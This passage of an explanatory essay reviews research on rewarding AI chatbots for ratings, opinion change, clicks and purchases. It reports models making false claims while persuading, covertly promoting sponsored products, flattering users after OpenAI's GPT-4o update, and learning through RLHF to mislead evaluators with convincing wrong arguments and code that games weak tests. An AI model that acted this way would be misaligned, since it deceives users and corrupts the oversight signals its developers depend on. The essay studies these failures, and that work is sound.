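Part of the effect lasted for a long time, which suggests that people were not merely being polite to the researchers, but this doesn't show how much of the original 12.9 points was sincere. The decline would include people who had exaggerated their agreement to please the researchers as well as people who were convinced but later forgot the arguments.

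Participants in the donation experiment received a new £1 bonus about four and a half months after their conversation. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on how much of it participants donated. The AI's estimated advantage over the canvassers was 1.4 points, with an interval from −2.2 to 5.0, so a small lasting advantage is possible.

What people do after being persuaded can have effects that outlast their change of opinion. A donation stays with the charity even if the donor would not give again. A subscription sold in a ten-minute chat can keep bringing in money long after the customer's enthusiasm has worn off, partly because of the inertia that Einav and colleagues measured. An opinion measured right after the chat may therefore overstate the lasting change in the customer's mind and still understate the seller's revenue.

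### False claims worked about as well as true ones

Hackenburg and colleagues also examined what made the AI better at changing opinions. An automated system picked out the factual claims in each conversation and checked them by searching the web. The AI made about 37 claims per conversation, or about 12 when slowed to human speed. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in how far they changed opinions. The number of accurate claims alone accounted for 75%, and accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion.

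Participants seemed largely unable to tell accurate claims from inaccurate ones. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had almost no correlation (r = .05) with participants' feeling that the persuader had lied or made things up. Their feeling of having learned a lot was as strongly associated with inaccurate claims as with accurate ones.

These are associations, since the researchers did not randomly insert false claims into conversations. A persuader who makes many claims may differ in other ways, and automated fact-checking makes mistakes. But based on these results, developers have little reason to expect that rewarding a model for changing opinions, or for how much people say they learned, would discourage it from making things up. The analysis covers only opinions. False claims might affect donations less, since factual claims in general seemed to affect behaviour less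 in the petition experiments, but nobody has compared how true and false claims affect donations.

### Commitments in politics, finance and health

The relationship between opinions and behaviour also varies with the subject. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) tested Google's Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. Participants discussed a public policy, an investment or a health supplement with the model, which had a hidden goal of steering them towards one option. A comparison group read cards that also favoured one option, so the results show how much more the AI influenced people than one-sided text did.

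Each participant then had two chances to act, one that committed them only in principle and one that involved money:

- After discussing a policy, they could sign an anonymous petition and donate part of their bonus to a campaign group.
- After discussing investments, they could ask to see a financial adviser and stake an extra bonus on the investment plan they had chosen.
- After discussing supplements, they could ask to see a health adviser and give up part of their bonus for a trial of the product.

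The campaign groups, investment funds and supplements were all fictitious, but participants did not know this. The table shows the share who took each step, combining two versions of the AI that the researchers analysed separately:

| | In principle: cards | In principle: AI | Money: cards | Money: AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy | 33.6% | 39.5% | 12.1% | 14.6% |
| Finance | 17.0% | 19.4% | 52.1% | 61.1% |
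| Health | 20.4% | 21.3% | 9.7% | 10.5% |

In the researchers' tests on public policy, the AI significantly increased commitments in principle but not commitments of money. On finance, it significantly increased only commitments of money, and on health it significantly increased neither. Taken at face value, this would mean that measuring one kind of behaviour is a poor substitute for measuring another.

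The contrast is weaker than it looks, at least for public policy. The AI multiplied the odds of signing the petition by 1.25 in one version and 1.34 in the other, and the odds of donating by 1.25 in both. These effects are nearly the same size, but the estimate for donations is less certain because far fewer people donated. With the two versions combined, donations rose by 2.6 percentage points (approximate 95% interval 0.2 to 4.9, before any correction for the number of tests), so the AI probably raised donations too. The contrast is a little clearer for finance, where the AI multiplied the odds of seeking advice by 1.16 to 1.20 and the odds of staking money by 1.38 to 1.52, though these estimates are also uncertain.

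The measures are hard to compare across topics. Staking money on an investment plan shows confidence in the plan, whichever fund the participant chose, so staking might rise after any conversation that makes finance seem less daunting. For public policy, Akbulut and colleagues say that the petition always matched the participant's final view, but elsewhere they describe it as matching the model's goal. If it matched the participant's view, someone who rejected the model's arguments could sign a petition for the opposite side and still count as having acted. In health, the cards were unusually persuasive, which left the AI less room to do better.

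Comparing the two versions of the AI avoids some of these problems, because both used the same tasks. One version was told to use manipulative techniques, such as appeals to fear or false urgency, and the other was given only its goal. In health, the manipulative version changed the preference of 55% of people who had started on the other side, and the other version changed 41%. Yet almost equal shares then asked for an adviser (21.4% and 21.1%) or paid for a trial (11.0% and 9.9%). A reward for changed preferences would have strongly favoured the manipulative version, while a reward for either behaviour would barely have distinguished between the two.

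On public policy, the model used manipulative techniques in 30.3% of its replies when told to and in 8.8% when not told to. The higher rate made no significant difference to beliefs or behaviour. These results don't establish that manipulation is ineffective, because the researchers tested only one model and eight techniques, and a model optimised on the outcome might use them more skilfully.

People in India were more likely than people in the UK or the US to commit themselves in the policy and health tasks, but less likely to strengthen their existing beliefs. These figures include people who only read the cards, so they mostly reflect how ready each group was to act, whoever was persuading them. A developer who collects opinions in one country and behaviour in another could easily mistake a difference between the countries for an effect of the messages.

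### Steering shoppers towards a book

A model can also change what people choose without first changing their opinion on any issue. Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, asked 2,012 American readers of ebooks to choose one from a catalogue of 5,495. Some used an ordinary search page, and others chatted with one of five AI models. The researchers randomly labelled a fifth of the books that each person saw as sponsored, so someone choosing without any influence would pick a sponsored book about 20% of the time. This is how often people chose one, and how many noticed any bias or promotion:

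| | Chose a sponsored book | Noticed any bias |
|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books first | 22.4% | 11.7% |
| Chat, sponsored books first, neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 10.7% |
| Chat, model promotes sponsored books | 61.2% | 22.3% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 39.9% |
| Chat, model promotes them but hides its intent | 40.7% | 14.6% |

The effect came from the persuasion, since chatting alone had little effect. Without a warning, fewer than one person in four noticed the promotion. Even with a warning and labels, 60% reported no bias, although some may have seen the labels without thinking of them as bias. The labels reduced the choice of sponsored books by only 5.7 points, which was not statistically significant.

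The models praised sponsored books lavishly and described them at greater length, methods that had little in common with the fact-heavy conversations that change political opinions. People were most likely to choose a sponsored book when the model also expressed reservations about the other books or described them flatly. Because the models chose their own methods in each conversation, this does not prove that presenting the other books less favourably caused the choice.

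Salvi and colleagues then offered people a choice between keeping their book and taking $1. Between 30% and 39% of each group kept the book, with no significant differences between groups. The researchers take this as a sign that the models had created genuine interest, because people should readily give up a book they did not want. Another possibility is that the models steered people between books they would have liked about equally, since the search system chose books that closely matched each person's request before labelling some of them as sponsored.

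After choosing between the book and the money, participants learned which books the researchers had promoted and could choose again. In the group where the model openly promoted sponsored books without labels, 26 of the 152 people who had kept their book now took the dollar, and 5 switched the other way. In the search group, 10 of 133 gave up their book and 5 did the reverse. Most people stood by their choice, but learning about the persuasion mattered to some.

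This experiment also comes close to testing intention against behaviour. In every group, people rated their likelihood of reading their book within a month at 4.2 to 4.4 out of 5 on average. Yet over 60% then gave up the book for a dollar, although the books in the catalogue cost $7.40 on average. The two measures don't cover exactly the same act, because a person could take the dollar and borrow the book. But a seller who relied on the stated likelihood of reading would have badly overestimated how much people valued their books.

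The answers don't show whether ranking the approaches by people's stated intentions would put them in the right order. The group that chatted with a neutral model gave the highest average likelihood of reading and was the least likely to keep the book, but the differences on both measures could easily be due to chance. Ratings of the experience are slightly more informative. All four chat groups rated it higher than the search group did, but none was significantly more likely to keep the book. Similarly, a newspaper could find that visitors enjoy talking to its chatbot but leave without subscribing.

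### Paid participants, small stakes and no delay

All four papers used paid participants. Someone who has agreed to spend ten minutes in a study will read a long reply that a visitor to a newspaper's website would close. This probably inflates the effects on both opinions and behaviour. It could also affect which approach works best, because an approach that needs 300 words of argument depends more on attention than one that offers help with a form.

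The behaviours also required little sacrifice. People gave their email address, a book they had just received, or part of a small bonus the researchers had paid them a few minutes earlier, whereas a visitor who takes out a real subscription pays her own money every month. Observing behaviour also does not remove the bias from wanting to please a researcher, since the experiments on demand effects showed that this can influence participants' actions too.

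Nearly all the behaviour took place within minutes of the conversation, which may be the most important limitation for comparing stated and behavioural signals. Participants had almost no time to forget, put things off or change their minds. This may also have made the planning approach less useful, since plans help most when people have to remember to act later.

Only a few of these measurements directly concern intentions. The petition experiments came close, because participants first said whether they wanted to sign and could then abandon the form. But the main results count only completed signatures, so they do not show whether some approaches led many people to say yes but then abandon the form. The newspaper would need to know this to decide whether "How likely are you to subscribe?" is a safe reward for its chatbot.

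## What does a model learn when rewarded for ratings and changed opinions?

Suppose a visitor tells the newspaper's chatbot that newspapers only print what their owners want. The newspaper could score the conversation in two ways without observing her behaviour. It could ask her opinion of the paper before and after the chat and reward the chatbot for the change, or it could ask for a thumbs-up or thumbs-down and reward the chatbot for her approval. Both are stated signals and easy to confuse, but they favour different replies. The chatbot might get a thumbs-up by agreeing with her complaint, but it has to disagree to change her mind.

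Models trained with either kind of reward have picked up unwanted habits. The reward may not have caused these habits, because they may have been there before or come from another part of the training. The best evidence comes from comparing models whose training differs only in the reward, and the studies so far vary in how close they come to this.

### Selecting replies that change opinions

The 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues include the largest test of opinion change as a reward. A version of GPT-4o, used as the reward model, scored at least 12 candidate replies at each turn, and participants saw the one it predicted would change their opinion most.

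The researchers compared this with a simpler method, in which they fine-tuned models to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations from an earlier study. They tried each method, both and neither on two open models (models whose parameters anyone can download and retrain). These are the persuasive effects, in percentage points of agreement relative to a control group:

| | Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | Llama 3.1, 405 billion parameters |
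|---|---|---|
| Neither | 5.9 | 7.6 |
| Imitation | 6.7 | 7.8 |
| Reward model | 9.0 | 9.8 |
| Both | 9.1 | 9.9 |

On average, the reward model added 2.32 points to a baseline of 7.3. Imitation added 0.26 points, which was indistinguishable from zero. With the reward model, the small Llama was about as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that people with little computing power could build highly persuasive systems this way. However, the reward model was a version of GPT-4o, so the whole system was not small.

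Imitation may have failed because a participant who is easy to persuade can change their opinion a lot even if the model's arguments are unremarkable. A model that imitates successful conversations also copies the parts that made no difference. A reward model trained on both successful and unsuccessful conversations has a better chance of learning what distinguishes them.

The gains were smaller for models that companies had already trained extensively, such as GPT-4.5 and Grok 3. The reward model made no difference to them in one study (−0.08 points) and added 0.80 points in another. The weighted average gain was 0.63 points, on a baseline of 9.8. The researchers suspect that these models' 12 candidate replies were too alike for best-of-n selection to help much.

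The reward model could probably have had a larger effect if it had been able to choose between strategies. All the candidates at a given turn followed the same randomly assigned strategy, such as telling stories or giving facts, so the reward model could pick a better story but not switch from stories to facts.

### More claims, and a smaller share of them true

Chance decided whether a participant talked to a version with the reward model, with imitation, with both or with neither. Differences between the conversations are therefore effects of the two methods. For the open models, they were:

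| | Reward model | Imitation |
|---|---|---|
| Opinion change | +2.3 points | +0.3 points (not significant) |
| Checkable claims per conversation | +1.15 | +0.42 |
| Share of claims rated accurate | −2.2 points | +4.9 points |
| How much people felt they had learned (0–100) | +3.3 points | +1.2 points |

GPT-4o counted the claims, and a version with web search rated their accuracy. On a sample of 198 messages, its ratings correlated at .84 with those of professional fact-checkers.

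Selecting replies for opinion change produced conversations from which people felt they had learned more, though a slightly smaller share of the claims was true. Participants in the researchers' later experiments mostly could not tell accurate claims from inaccurate ones, so false claims can also produce this feeling of having learned, and a model can exploit that part of the signal.

The extra claims explain only part of the reward model's success, however. When the researchers compared strategies, each additional claim went with 0.30 points more opinion change. At that rate, 1.15 extra claims would account for

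$$1.15 \times 0.30 \approx 0.35$$

of the 2.32 points. Imitation also raised the feeling of having learned by more than a third as much as the reward model did, but raised opinion change by only about a ninth as much. The reward model must have favoured something else too, perhaps claims that answered what the participant had just said.

False claims do not seem to have made the models more persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues told the larger Llama model to use fabricated information and compared it with the same model told to give facts. The fabricating version was no more persuasive (−0.73 points, not significant). This is a weak test, because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 points. But across all the conditions in the three studies, the researchers also found no sign that inaccurate claims increased persuasion once they accounted for the total number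 of claims. The inaccuracies most likely arose because the reward did not depend on accuracy, and models that produce more claims make more mistakes.

The reward model had no detectable effect on accuracy in the companies' models. In the larger study, the estimated change was −0.3 points (95% interval −1.1 to 0.5). The strategy a model followed affected accuracy much more. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to give facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. Giving facts was also the most persuasive strategy overall. A developer who let the reward model choose between strategies would therefore probably see a larger gain in persuasion and a larger loss of accuracy than this study found.

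The same March version was 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, but the share of its claims that were accurate was 12.5 points lower. The two versions differed in their training by OpenAI, which the researchers could not inspect, so nobody can use their data to trace this much larger drop in accuracy to a particular reward.

### The GPT-4o update that agreed too much

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a later update to GPT-4o in which the company made users' approval part of the reward. OpenAI finished releasing the update in ChatGPT on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later because the model had become sycophantic, meaning it tried to please users even when it should have disagreed. According to OpenAI, the model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

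The GPT-4o update introduced a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI says these ratings are often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But users sometimes prefer replies that agree with them. OpenAI believes the update's changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company's first statement on the episode, also attributed the sycophancy to too much focus on short-term feedback.

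The model probably earned reward by agreeing with users, but the evidence is weaker than a controlled comparison would provide. The update also changed how the model used memory and recent data, and OpenAI describes its conclusion as an early assessment. OpenAI does not report training an otherwise identical version without the thumbs-up ratings.

The episode is better evidence of how such a fault can get past a developer's checks. Before the release, OpenAI gave the new version to a small number of users and looked at their ratings, their preferences between pairs of replies and how they used the product. The results were good. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy, and it released the update because users seemed to like it. It later called this the wrong decision.

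The users' ratings could hardly have revealed the problem. If people reward agreement during training, they will probably also reward it in a test. A newspaper that trained its chatbot on visitors' ratings would need to check the result another way, such as by measuring whether the chatbot corrects visitors who have misunderstood the price.

### How approval made wrong answers more convincing

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) had already shown a related problem in a controlled experiment, reported in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They used reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) to train small models on two tasks with known right answers. In one, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a computer program.

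For the reading task, the researchers tried one reward that imitated people's judgements of answers and arguments for this type of question, and another based on users' general preferences between chatbot replies. They had too few human judgements for programming, so they rewarded the model when its program passed the two easiest tests in the data set. This imitated their evaluators, who wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program.

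New evaluators then judged outputs from before and after training, without knowing which was which. They had three minutes per reading question and ten per program. "Approval" is the share of all outputs that they considered correct, and the last two columns show how often they accepted a wrong output:

| Task and reward | Change in approval | Wrong outputs accepted before | Wrong outputs accepted after |
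|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgements of answers | +6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, general preferences | +9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two easy tests | +14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Approval rose in all three cases, while correctness barely changed. Harder questions cannot explain the increase in accepted errors, because the researchers measured it only on questions the model got wrong both before and after training. The evaluators did not become careless either. They used the full three minutes on the reading questions and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs than on the original's.

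In the reading task, the model learned to exploit evaluators' preference for fluent arguments. Before training, its errors were often easy to spot because it argued for one answer and then drifted towards the other, or invented evidence unrelated to the question. After training, its arguments for wrong answers were consistent and included plausible statistics or well-chosen quotations. Evaluators also more often marked wrong arguments as correct with 100% confidence.

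In programming, the evaluators' weakness was that they relied on a few simple tests. The trained model's programs were harder to read, which pushed evaluators towards testing instead of following the logic. In one example, the trained model's program passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 27% of the full set. The original model's program for the same problem passed 58% of the full set but failed the evaluator's first test.

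Wen and colleagues then repeated the training with correctness as the reward, a comparison missing from OpenAI's account. This time correctness improved, and evaluators' acceptance of wrong outputs rose much less. This is good evidence that the imperfect reward, rather than reinforcement learning alone, caused the deception. The evidence is weaker for the reading task, because the new reward depended only on the chosen answer and so did not encourage better arguments, whether honest or dishonest. Evaluators also often answered that they were unsure.

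The time limits may also have made the problem look worse than it would with careful readers. The reading passages averaged about 5,000 tokens (word fragments), which take perhaps 15 minutes to read, so evaluators with three minutes had to take some of the argument on trust. But a visitor who rates a newspaper's chatbot will usually spend much less than three minutes checking its answers.

### When training amplifies agreement

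Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out mathematically when a reward learned from human preferences makes a model agree more with false beliefs. Suppose that a visitor wrongly believes she can cancel her subscription online, when she would have to phone. Let $p$ be the share of the starting model's replies that agree with her. In the notation used earlier, where $r$ is the reward and a smaller $\beta$ allows more drift from the starting model, the best possible solution changes that share by

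$$p_{\text{new}} - p = \frac{p(1-p)\,(m_{\text{agree}} - m_{\text{correct}})}{p\,m_{\text{agree}} + (1-p)\,m_{\text{correct}}}.$$

Here $m_{\text{agree}}$ is the average of $e^{r/\beta}$ over the replies that agree with her, and $m_{\text{correct}}$ is the same average over the replies that correct her. Agreement becomes more common whenever $m_{\text{agree}}$ is larger than $m_{\text{correct}}$.

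When $\beta$ is large, this amounts to comparing the average scores of the two kinds of reply, but when $\beta$ is small, a few replies with very high scores can outweigh all the others. Suppose that before training, the chatbot agrees with the visitor in 20% of its replies and corrects the visitor in the rest. Every correction scores 1. Of the agreeing replies, 90% score 0 and 10% are charming enough to score 4, so they average only 0.4. Training with $\beta = 10$ reduces agreement to 19%, and training with $\beta = 1$ raises it to 37%.

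Best-of-n selection has the same weakness. In this example, choosing from 12 candidates would give the visitor an agreeing reply 22% of the time, and choosing from 100 would do so 87% of the time. A developer who checked only the average scores would wrongly conclude that the reward favoured corrections.

Shapira and colleagues found that reward models commonly score agreement higher than correction, and that this difference predicts which way a model's behaviour drifts. They derive the smallest penalty that stops agreement from increasing. In the example with $\beta = 1$, subtracting 0.85 points from every agreeing reply would keep agreement at 20%. The developer has to know which beliefs are false, though, or the penalty will also discourage the chatbot from agreeing with visitors who are right.

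The factor $p(1-p)$ means that training can only amplify agreement that is already there. If the starting chatbot never accepted the false belief, $p$ would start at zero and stay there. The effect of rewarding approval therefore depends on how much the model agreed with people beforehand.

A model learns quite a lot when rewarded for ratings and changed opinions, according to *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026). The study covered 13 versions of models from five families at different stages of training. The first stage was the base model, which has only learned to predict text, followed by supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates example replies, and then training on people's preferences.

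Every base model tested moved towards a wrong answer when a claim supporting it ("I think the answer is B") came before a multiple-choice question. Base models also gave more weight to a professor's claim than to one from a stranger who is usually wrong. Models therefore learn this deference from their training text, before anyone rates their replies.

When a user replied "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", most base models kept their correct answers, but later versions abandoned them more often. The released models abandoned more than half of the answers they had held least firmly and between 6% and 52% of those held most firmly. When the user named a wrong alternative, the released models switched to it in 61% to 100% of cases.

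Models already gave way like this after supervised fine-tuning, before any reward for approval. Preference training then reduced the tendency in the Tülu 3 models, but in the OLMo 2 models it grew at every stage. Yao and colleagues also cite a 2026 study by Blank and others in which it grew mainly during preference training. A reward for approval is therefore not the only source of sycophancy, though it is one of them. Human ratings may still have indirectly influenced the fine-tuned models, because developers often use replies from existing models as training examples, and those existing models may have learned from ratings.

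These results come from single-letter answers, mostly by models with seven or eight billion parameters that did not reason before answering. They may not apply to the much larger reasoning models that companies now sell.

### Is a changed opinion harder to fake?

Opinion change is arguably a better reward than approval. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, the reward came from changes in participants' views rather than their ratings of the chatbot. Agreeing with a sceptic would not have raised the reward, because the sceptic's view would have stayed the same. Fluency can still help, but only if it changes the person's view.

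A month after talking to GPT-4o, participants still showed 36% to 42% of the original persuasive effect, which is hard to explain as politeness towards a chatbot.

The control group gives less protection than it seems to, because its members had no persuasive conversation and so no persuader to please. If a chatbot makes the expected answer obvious and people give it to be agreeable, subtracting the control group's answers doesn't remove that error. The researchers used the control group to check how persuasive each version was, but not in the reward. They trained the reward model only on data from people who had talked to a persuasive model. The result is credible because people were randomly assigned to versions and part of the effect remained a month later.

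More persuasive conversations may even leave people better informed. Across the three studies, 81% of the models' claims were accurate. The average conversation contained 5.6 claims, of which 16% were inaccurate, or about five accurate claims and one inaccurate one. With the most persuasive combinations of model, instructions and training, there were 22.5 claims, of which 30% were inaccurate, or about 16 accurate claims and seven inaccurate ones.

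It is unclear whether the second person knows more, because the researchers asked people how much they felt they had learned but did not test their knowledge. The claims also supported only one side. A newspaper's chatbot could make 16 true claims about its reporting and still leave a visitor with a false idea of what a subscription costs.

If false claims persuade no better than true ones, a developer could penalise inaccurate claims and probably lose little persuasiveness. Hackenburg and colleagues did not try this. Such a reward would make the chatbot more honest, but it would still favour replies that change opinions, and in the petition experiments opinion change poorly predicted what got people to sign.

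## What does a model learn when rewarded for clicks and purchases?

If the newspaper rewards its chatbot for clicks or payments, it no longer matters whether visitors' answers match their behaviour. But the newspaper has to worry about how the chatbot gets those clicks and payments, because they are recorded the same way whether a visitor was informed, misled or about to subscribe anyway.

Most of the evidence comes from advertising companies, which observe clicks on an enormous scale. Their models write short advertisements and do not hold conversations.

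### How Meta trained AdLlama

AdLlama is a language model that Meta trained to write advertisements for Facebook. An advertiser types a text, the model suggests variations, and the advertiser can use them, edit them or ignore them, with a limit of five versions per ad. An earlier model in the same tool had only learned to imitate a set of good examples. Jiang and colleagues took an improved version of that model and trained it further on clicks, in three steps:

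1. They collected past ads for which an advertiser had tried several texts with the same picture, title and target audience. People had written all the texts, and each had at least 2,000 views. This gave about 7 million pairs, ordered by click-through rate.
2. They trained a reward model on these pairs. On pairs it had not seen, it picked the more-clicked text about 57% of the time. They also tried predicting the click-through rate itself, but that version was worse at ordering similar texts.
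3. They used reinforcement learning to make high-scoring texts more likely. The model tended to write ads that were too long, so they subtracted a penalty for length as well as the usual drift penalty.

Comparing ads that differ only in their text keeps a product's popularity from raising the reward model's score for the text. The comparison may not fully remove the effect of differences between readers. The tool that supplied the data searches for the best text while the ad is running, and if it showed two texts to different kinds of people, some of the difference in clicks came from who saw each text.

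The reward model also had faults that training could exploit. After a certain number of steps, the ads became repetitive or irrelevant even though their scores kept rising. Jiang and colleagues therefore chose a saved version of the model using a second reward model, trained on different data, and a small set of stated human preferences, instead of relying on the behavioural reward alone.

### What the ten-week test measured

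From February to April 2024, Meta randomly gave 34,849 American advertisers either AdLlama or the imitation model. Advertisers with AdLlama had a 6.7% higher click-through rate (p = .0296), roughly 3.3% compared with 3.1%. The 95% confidence interval for the increase is wide, from about 0.7% to 13.2%. The number of views did not change detectably, so the higher rate came from extra clicks.

Advertisers with AdLlama also created 18.5% more variations, about 19.9 each compared with 16.8, although they did not create more ads. Jiang and colleagues take this as a sign that advertisers liked the suggestions. The increase also complicates the main result, because Facebook tends to show whichever variation performs best. With more variations to choose from, some of the extra clicks could come from better selection rather than better writing. This matters for judging what the model learned, though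 not for an advertiser deciding whether to use the tool.

The test did not measure purchases, returned products, the accuracy of the ads or what readers later thought of the product. Clicks were only a proxy for sales. If the share of clicks that led to a purchase had fallen by 6.3%, the extra clicks would have brought no extra sales:

$$1.067 \times 0.937 \approx 1.$$

Nothing suggests that this happened, but a reward for clicks would not have prevented it.

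### Why 57% and 58% are not like for like

The reward model's 57% and the 58% that O'Keefe found for people's ratings of persuasiveness measure different things, so their similarity doesn't show that training on 7 million pairs achieved little. The reward model predicted clicks on ads like those it had trained on, while the ratings were used to predict how much messages persuaded people across many different studies.

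The difficulty of the pairs also matters. Suppose two ads have true click-through rates of 3.1% and 3.3%, and each gets 2,000 views. Chance will often put the worse one ahead, so a perfect judge of the true rates would agree with the recorded winner only about 64% of the time. On pairs like these, 57% agreement would represent about half the possible improvement over a coin toss.

Accuracy is much higher when researchers choose pairs with a clear winner. *Grounding Language Models in Revealed Audience Behavior* (Jung and An, 2026) used randomised headline tests from the news site Upworthy, taking from each test the pair of headlines with the most clearly different click rates. An 8-billion-parameter language model picked the more-clicked headline 53.7% of the time when asked which one it would click, and 86.5% of the time after training on clicks. But a simple classifier that looked only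 at words and pairs of words got 69.4%, so these pairs were much easier than Meta's. The 86.5% can fairly be compared with the 53.7%, because the model and headlines were the same, but not with the 57%.

### Product titles trained on clicks

Chen, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *CTR-Driven Ad Text Generation via Online Feedback Preference Optimization*, trained a model to write product titles for an Alibaba shopping platform. They generated five titles for each of 200,000 products, in the style of titles that had done well before, and tested them against human-written titles for two weeks. Whenever a generated title got a higher click-through rate than the human-written one, they used the two as a training pair. They then fine-tuned the model on these pairs without a separate reward model.

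Noise was a serious problem. An early version, trained on 50,000 pairs, beat the human title for only 42.1% of products. Separate models trained on products with up to 100, 101 to 500 and more than 500 views picked the better title in 52.3%, 54.9% and 57.6% of test pairs, respectively. The final system gave more weight to pairs with a large difference in clicks, and halved a pair's weight if a parallel test did not give the same winner.

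They compared this system with simpler ones on a million new products:

| How the model wrote titles | Beat the human title | Click-through rate against human titles |
|---|---|---|
| From simple instructions | 41.0% | −9.8% |
| In the style of one successful title | 48.7% | −0.6% |
| After imitating the most-clicked generated titles | 52.3% | +0.9% |
| After training on pairs | 56.0% | +3.5% |
| After training on weighted pairs | 60.2% | +4.8% |

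A model that wrote fluent titles without click data therefore did worse than the people it was meant to replace. The final system raised the click-through rate by 1.11% and revenue per thousand views by 1.02% on the platform's full traffic. The revenue figure is weak evidence of extra purchases, because if advertisers pay per click, more clicks raise revenue even when shoppers don't buy more.

Much of what the model learned looks harmless. For example, it put an important feature in brackets at the start of a title, such as "[IPX7 Waterproof]" for an electric toothbrush. Chen and colleagues instructed the model not to invent prices, promotions, delivery terms or endorsements. This instruction is weaker than a penalty, because training would still reward the model for an invented discount that got clicks.

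### Adding purchases to the reward

*RELATE* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at the Chinese search company Baidu that writes ads shown beside search results. Its reward includes a prediction of how likely a person who sees the ad is to click and then convert. The reward also includes scores for length and format, for "semantic quality" (being correct, relevant and within advertising rules) and for avoiding overused phrases.

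Wang and colleagues added these parts one at a time and compared the models after 150 training steps:

| What the reward included | Predicted conversion rate | Semantic quality | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length and format | 0.128% | 0.881 | 0.478 |
| The same, plus conversions | 0.450% | 0.658 | 0.211 |
| The same, plus diversity | 0.320% | 0.621 | 0.894 |
| The same, plus semantic quality | 0.184% | 0.935 | 0.923 |
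| The same, with some penalties applied to individual words | 0.203% | 0.939 | 0.965 |

Rewarding conversions more than tripled the predicted conversion rate, but the ads became less accurate, less relevant, less compliant and more alike. The constraints fixed these problems but removed most of the gain. The conversion reward had added 0.322 percentage points, and the full system kept 0.075 of them, a little under a quarter.

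The unconstrained ads may have scored higher because exaggerated or misleading claims really do sell more. Or they may have exploited errors in the prediction and would have sold no more than the others. The table reports only predicted conversions, so it cannot show which explanation is correct. The constrained models might also have caught up with more training.

When Wang and colleagues tested the full system on real users, conversions per view were 9.19% higher than with an older production model. A newer model, trained to imitate successful ads without reinforcement learning, had already gained 5.25% over the same baseline, so the full system improved on it by about 3.7%. The share of ads that passed Baidu's compliance checks was 94.0% for the full system, 82.7% for the imitation model and 73.0% for the older one. A developer can therefore reward conversions and still get more compliant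 ads, as long as the reward also includes compliance.

### Curiosity without content

A reader clicks before seeing what is behind the link, so a click earns the same reward whether or not the article contains what the headline led the reader to expect. The newspaper's chatbot could earn clicks with "There's one thing about your street you should know", even if the paper had never written about the street.

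In *Clickbait?*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2019) used a related signal to train a model to write sensational headlines. They built a scorer that distinguished online headlines with many comments from plain machine-written ones, and used its score as the reward. Maximising the score produced unnatural phrases, so they balanced it against imitating ordinary headlines. People then judged 60.8% of the model's headlines to be sensational. The result shows that such a reward can teach a sensational style, but not that every reward for engagement will, because the model was small by present standards and the researchers were aiming for that style.

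Training on clicks can teach a model to avoid some tricks associated with clickbait. In Jung and An's data, headlines with a question mark got fewer clicks than rival headlines without one (r = −.17). The untrained model preferred the questions, and training on clicks corrected this. But one of their examples suggests that readers may still reward a headline for withholding information. The winner, "She says this superhero has a mental illness and I agree", had a click rate of 1.20%. The loser named Batman, ended in a question and got 0.27%. The researchers selected this pair to illustrate the effect of question marks, and the headlines differ in several ways, so it is weak evidence of how common the pattern is.

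One remedy is a separate score for clickbait. In *LLM-guided headline rewriting for clickability enhancement without clickbait*, Aperstein, Halifa and colleagues (2026) use two guide models to steer a language model as it rewrites a headline. One promotes features that attract readers, while the other discourages exaggeration. The second guide can only suppress what it detects as clickbait, so a false but calmly worded headline could pass.

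### False urgency and ease of acting

A model can invent a deadline and earn reward for sales that would have happened later anyway. Suppose that 6% of the newspaper's visitors subscribe within a week of talking to the chatbot and another 4% do so over the next three months. If the chatbot says the offer ends tonight, 8% subscribe in the first week and 2% later. The total is 10% either way, but a reward that counts only first-week subscriptions is a third higher with the deadline.

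The Baidu ads include one example of urgent language. For a search about correcting short-sightedness, the trained model wrote a title that told parents to "Seize the Critical Window for Vision Correction". The earlier model's title was also a little alarming, as it told mothers to take the problem seriously. The trained model's ad for a weight-loss search warned against trying to lose weight quickly. These examples do not establish that rewarding conversions made the ads more urgent, or that the urgency was false. Akbulut and colleagues told a model to use such techniques but did not reward it for results. None of this evidence tests whether a model trained on purchases would start to invent deadlines.

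A behavioural reward also favours anything that makes the rewarded action easier, which is often good for the visitor. In the petition experiments, helping people plan and leading them through small commitments produced more signatures than facts about the issue did. A newspaper's chatbot could sell more subscriptions by filling in an address or explaining the payment page for people who already want to subscribe.

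But the chatbot would earn the same reward for rushing customers past the renewal terms, and it would earn nothing for making cancellation easy. AdLlama and the Chinese systems cannot show whether a model would learn this, because they wrote only the ad and did not control the checkout. A chatbot that can complete the order has more ways to make buying easier, including letting customers agree to terms they haven't read.

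### Visitors who were about to buy

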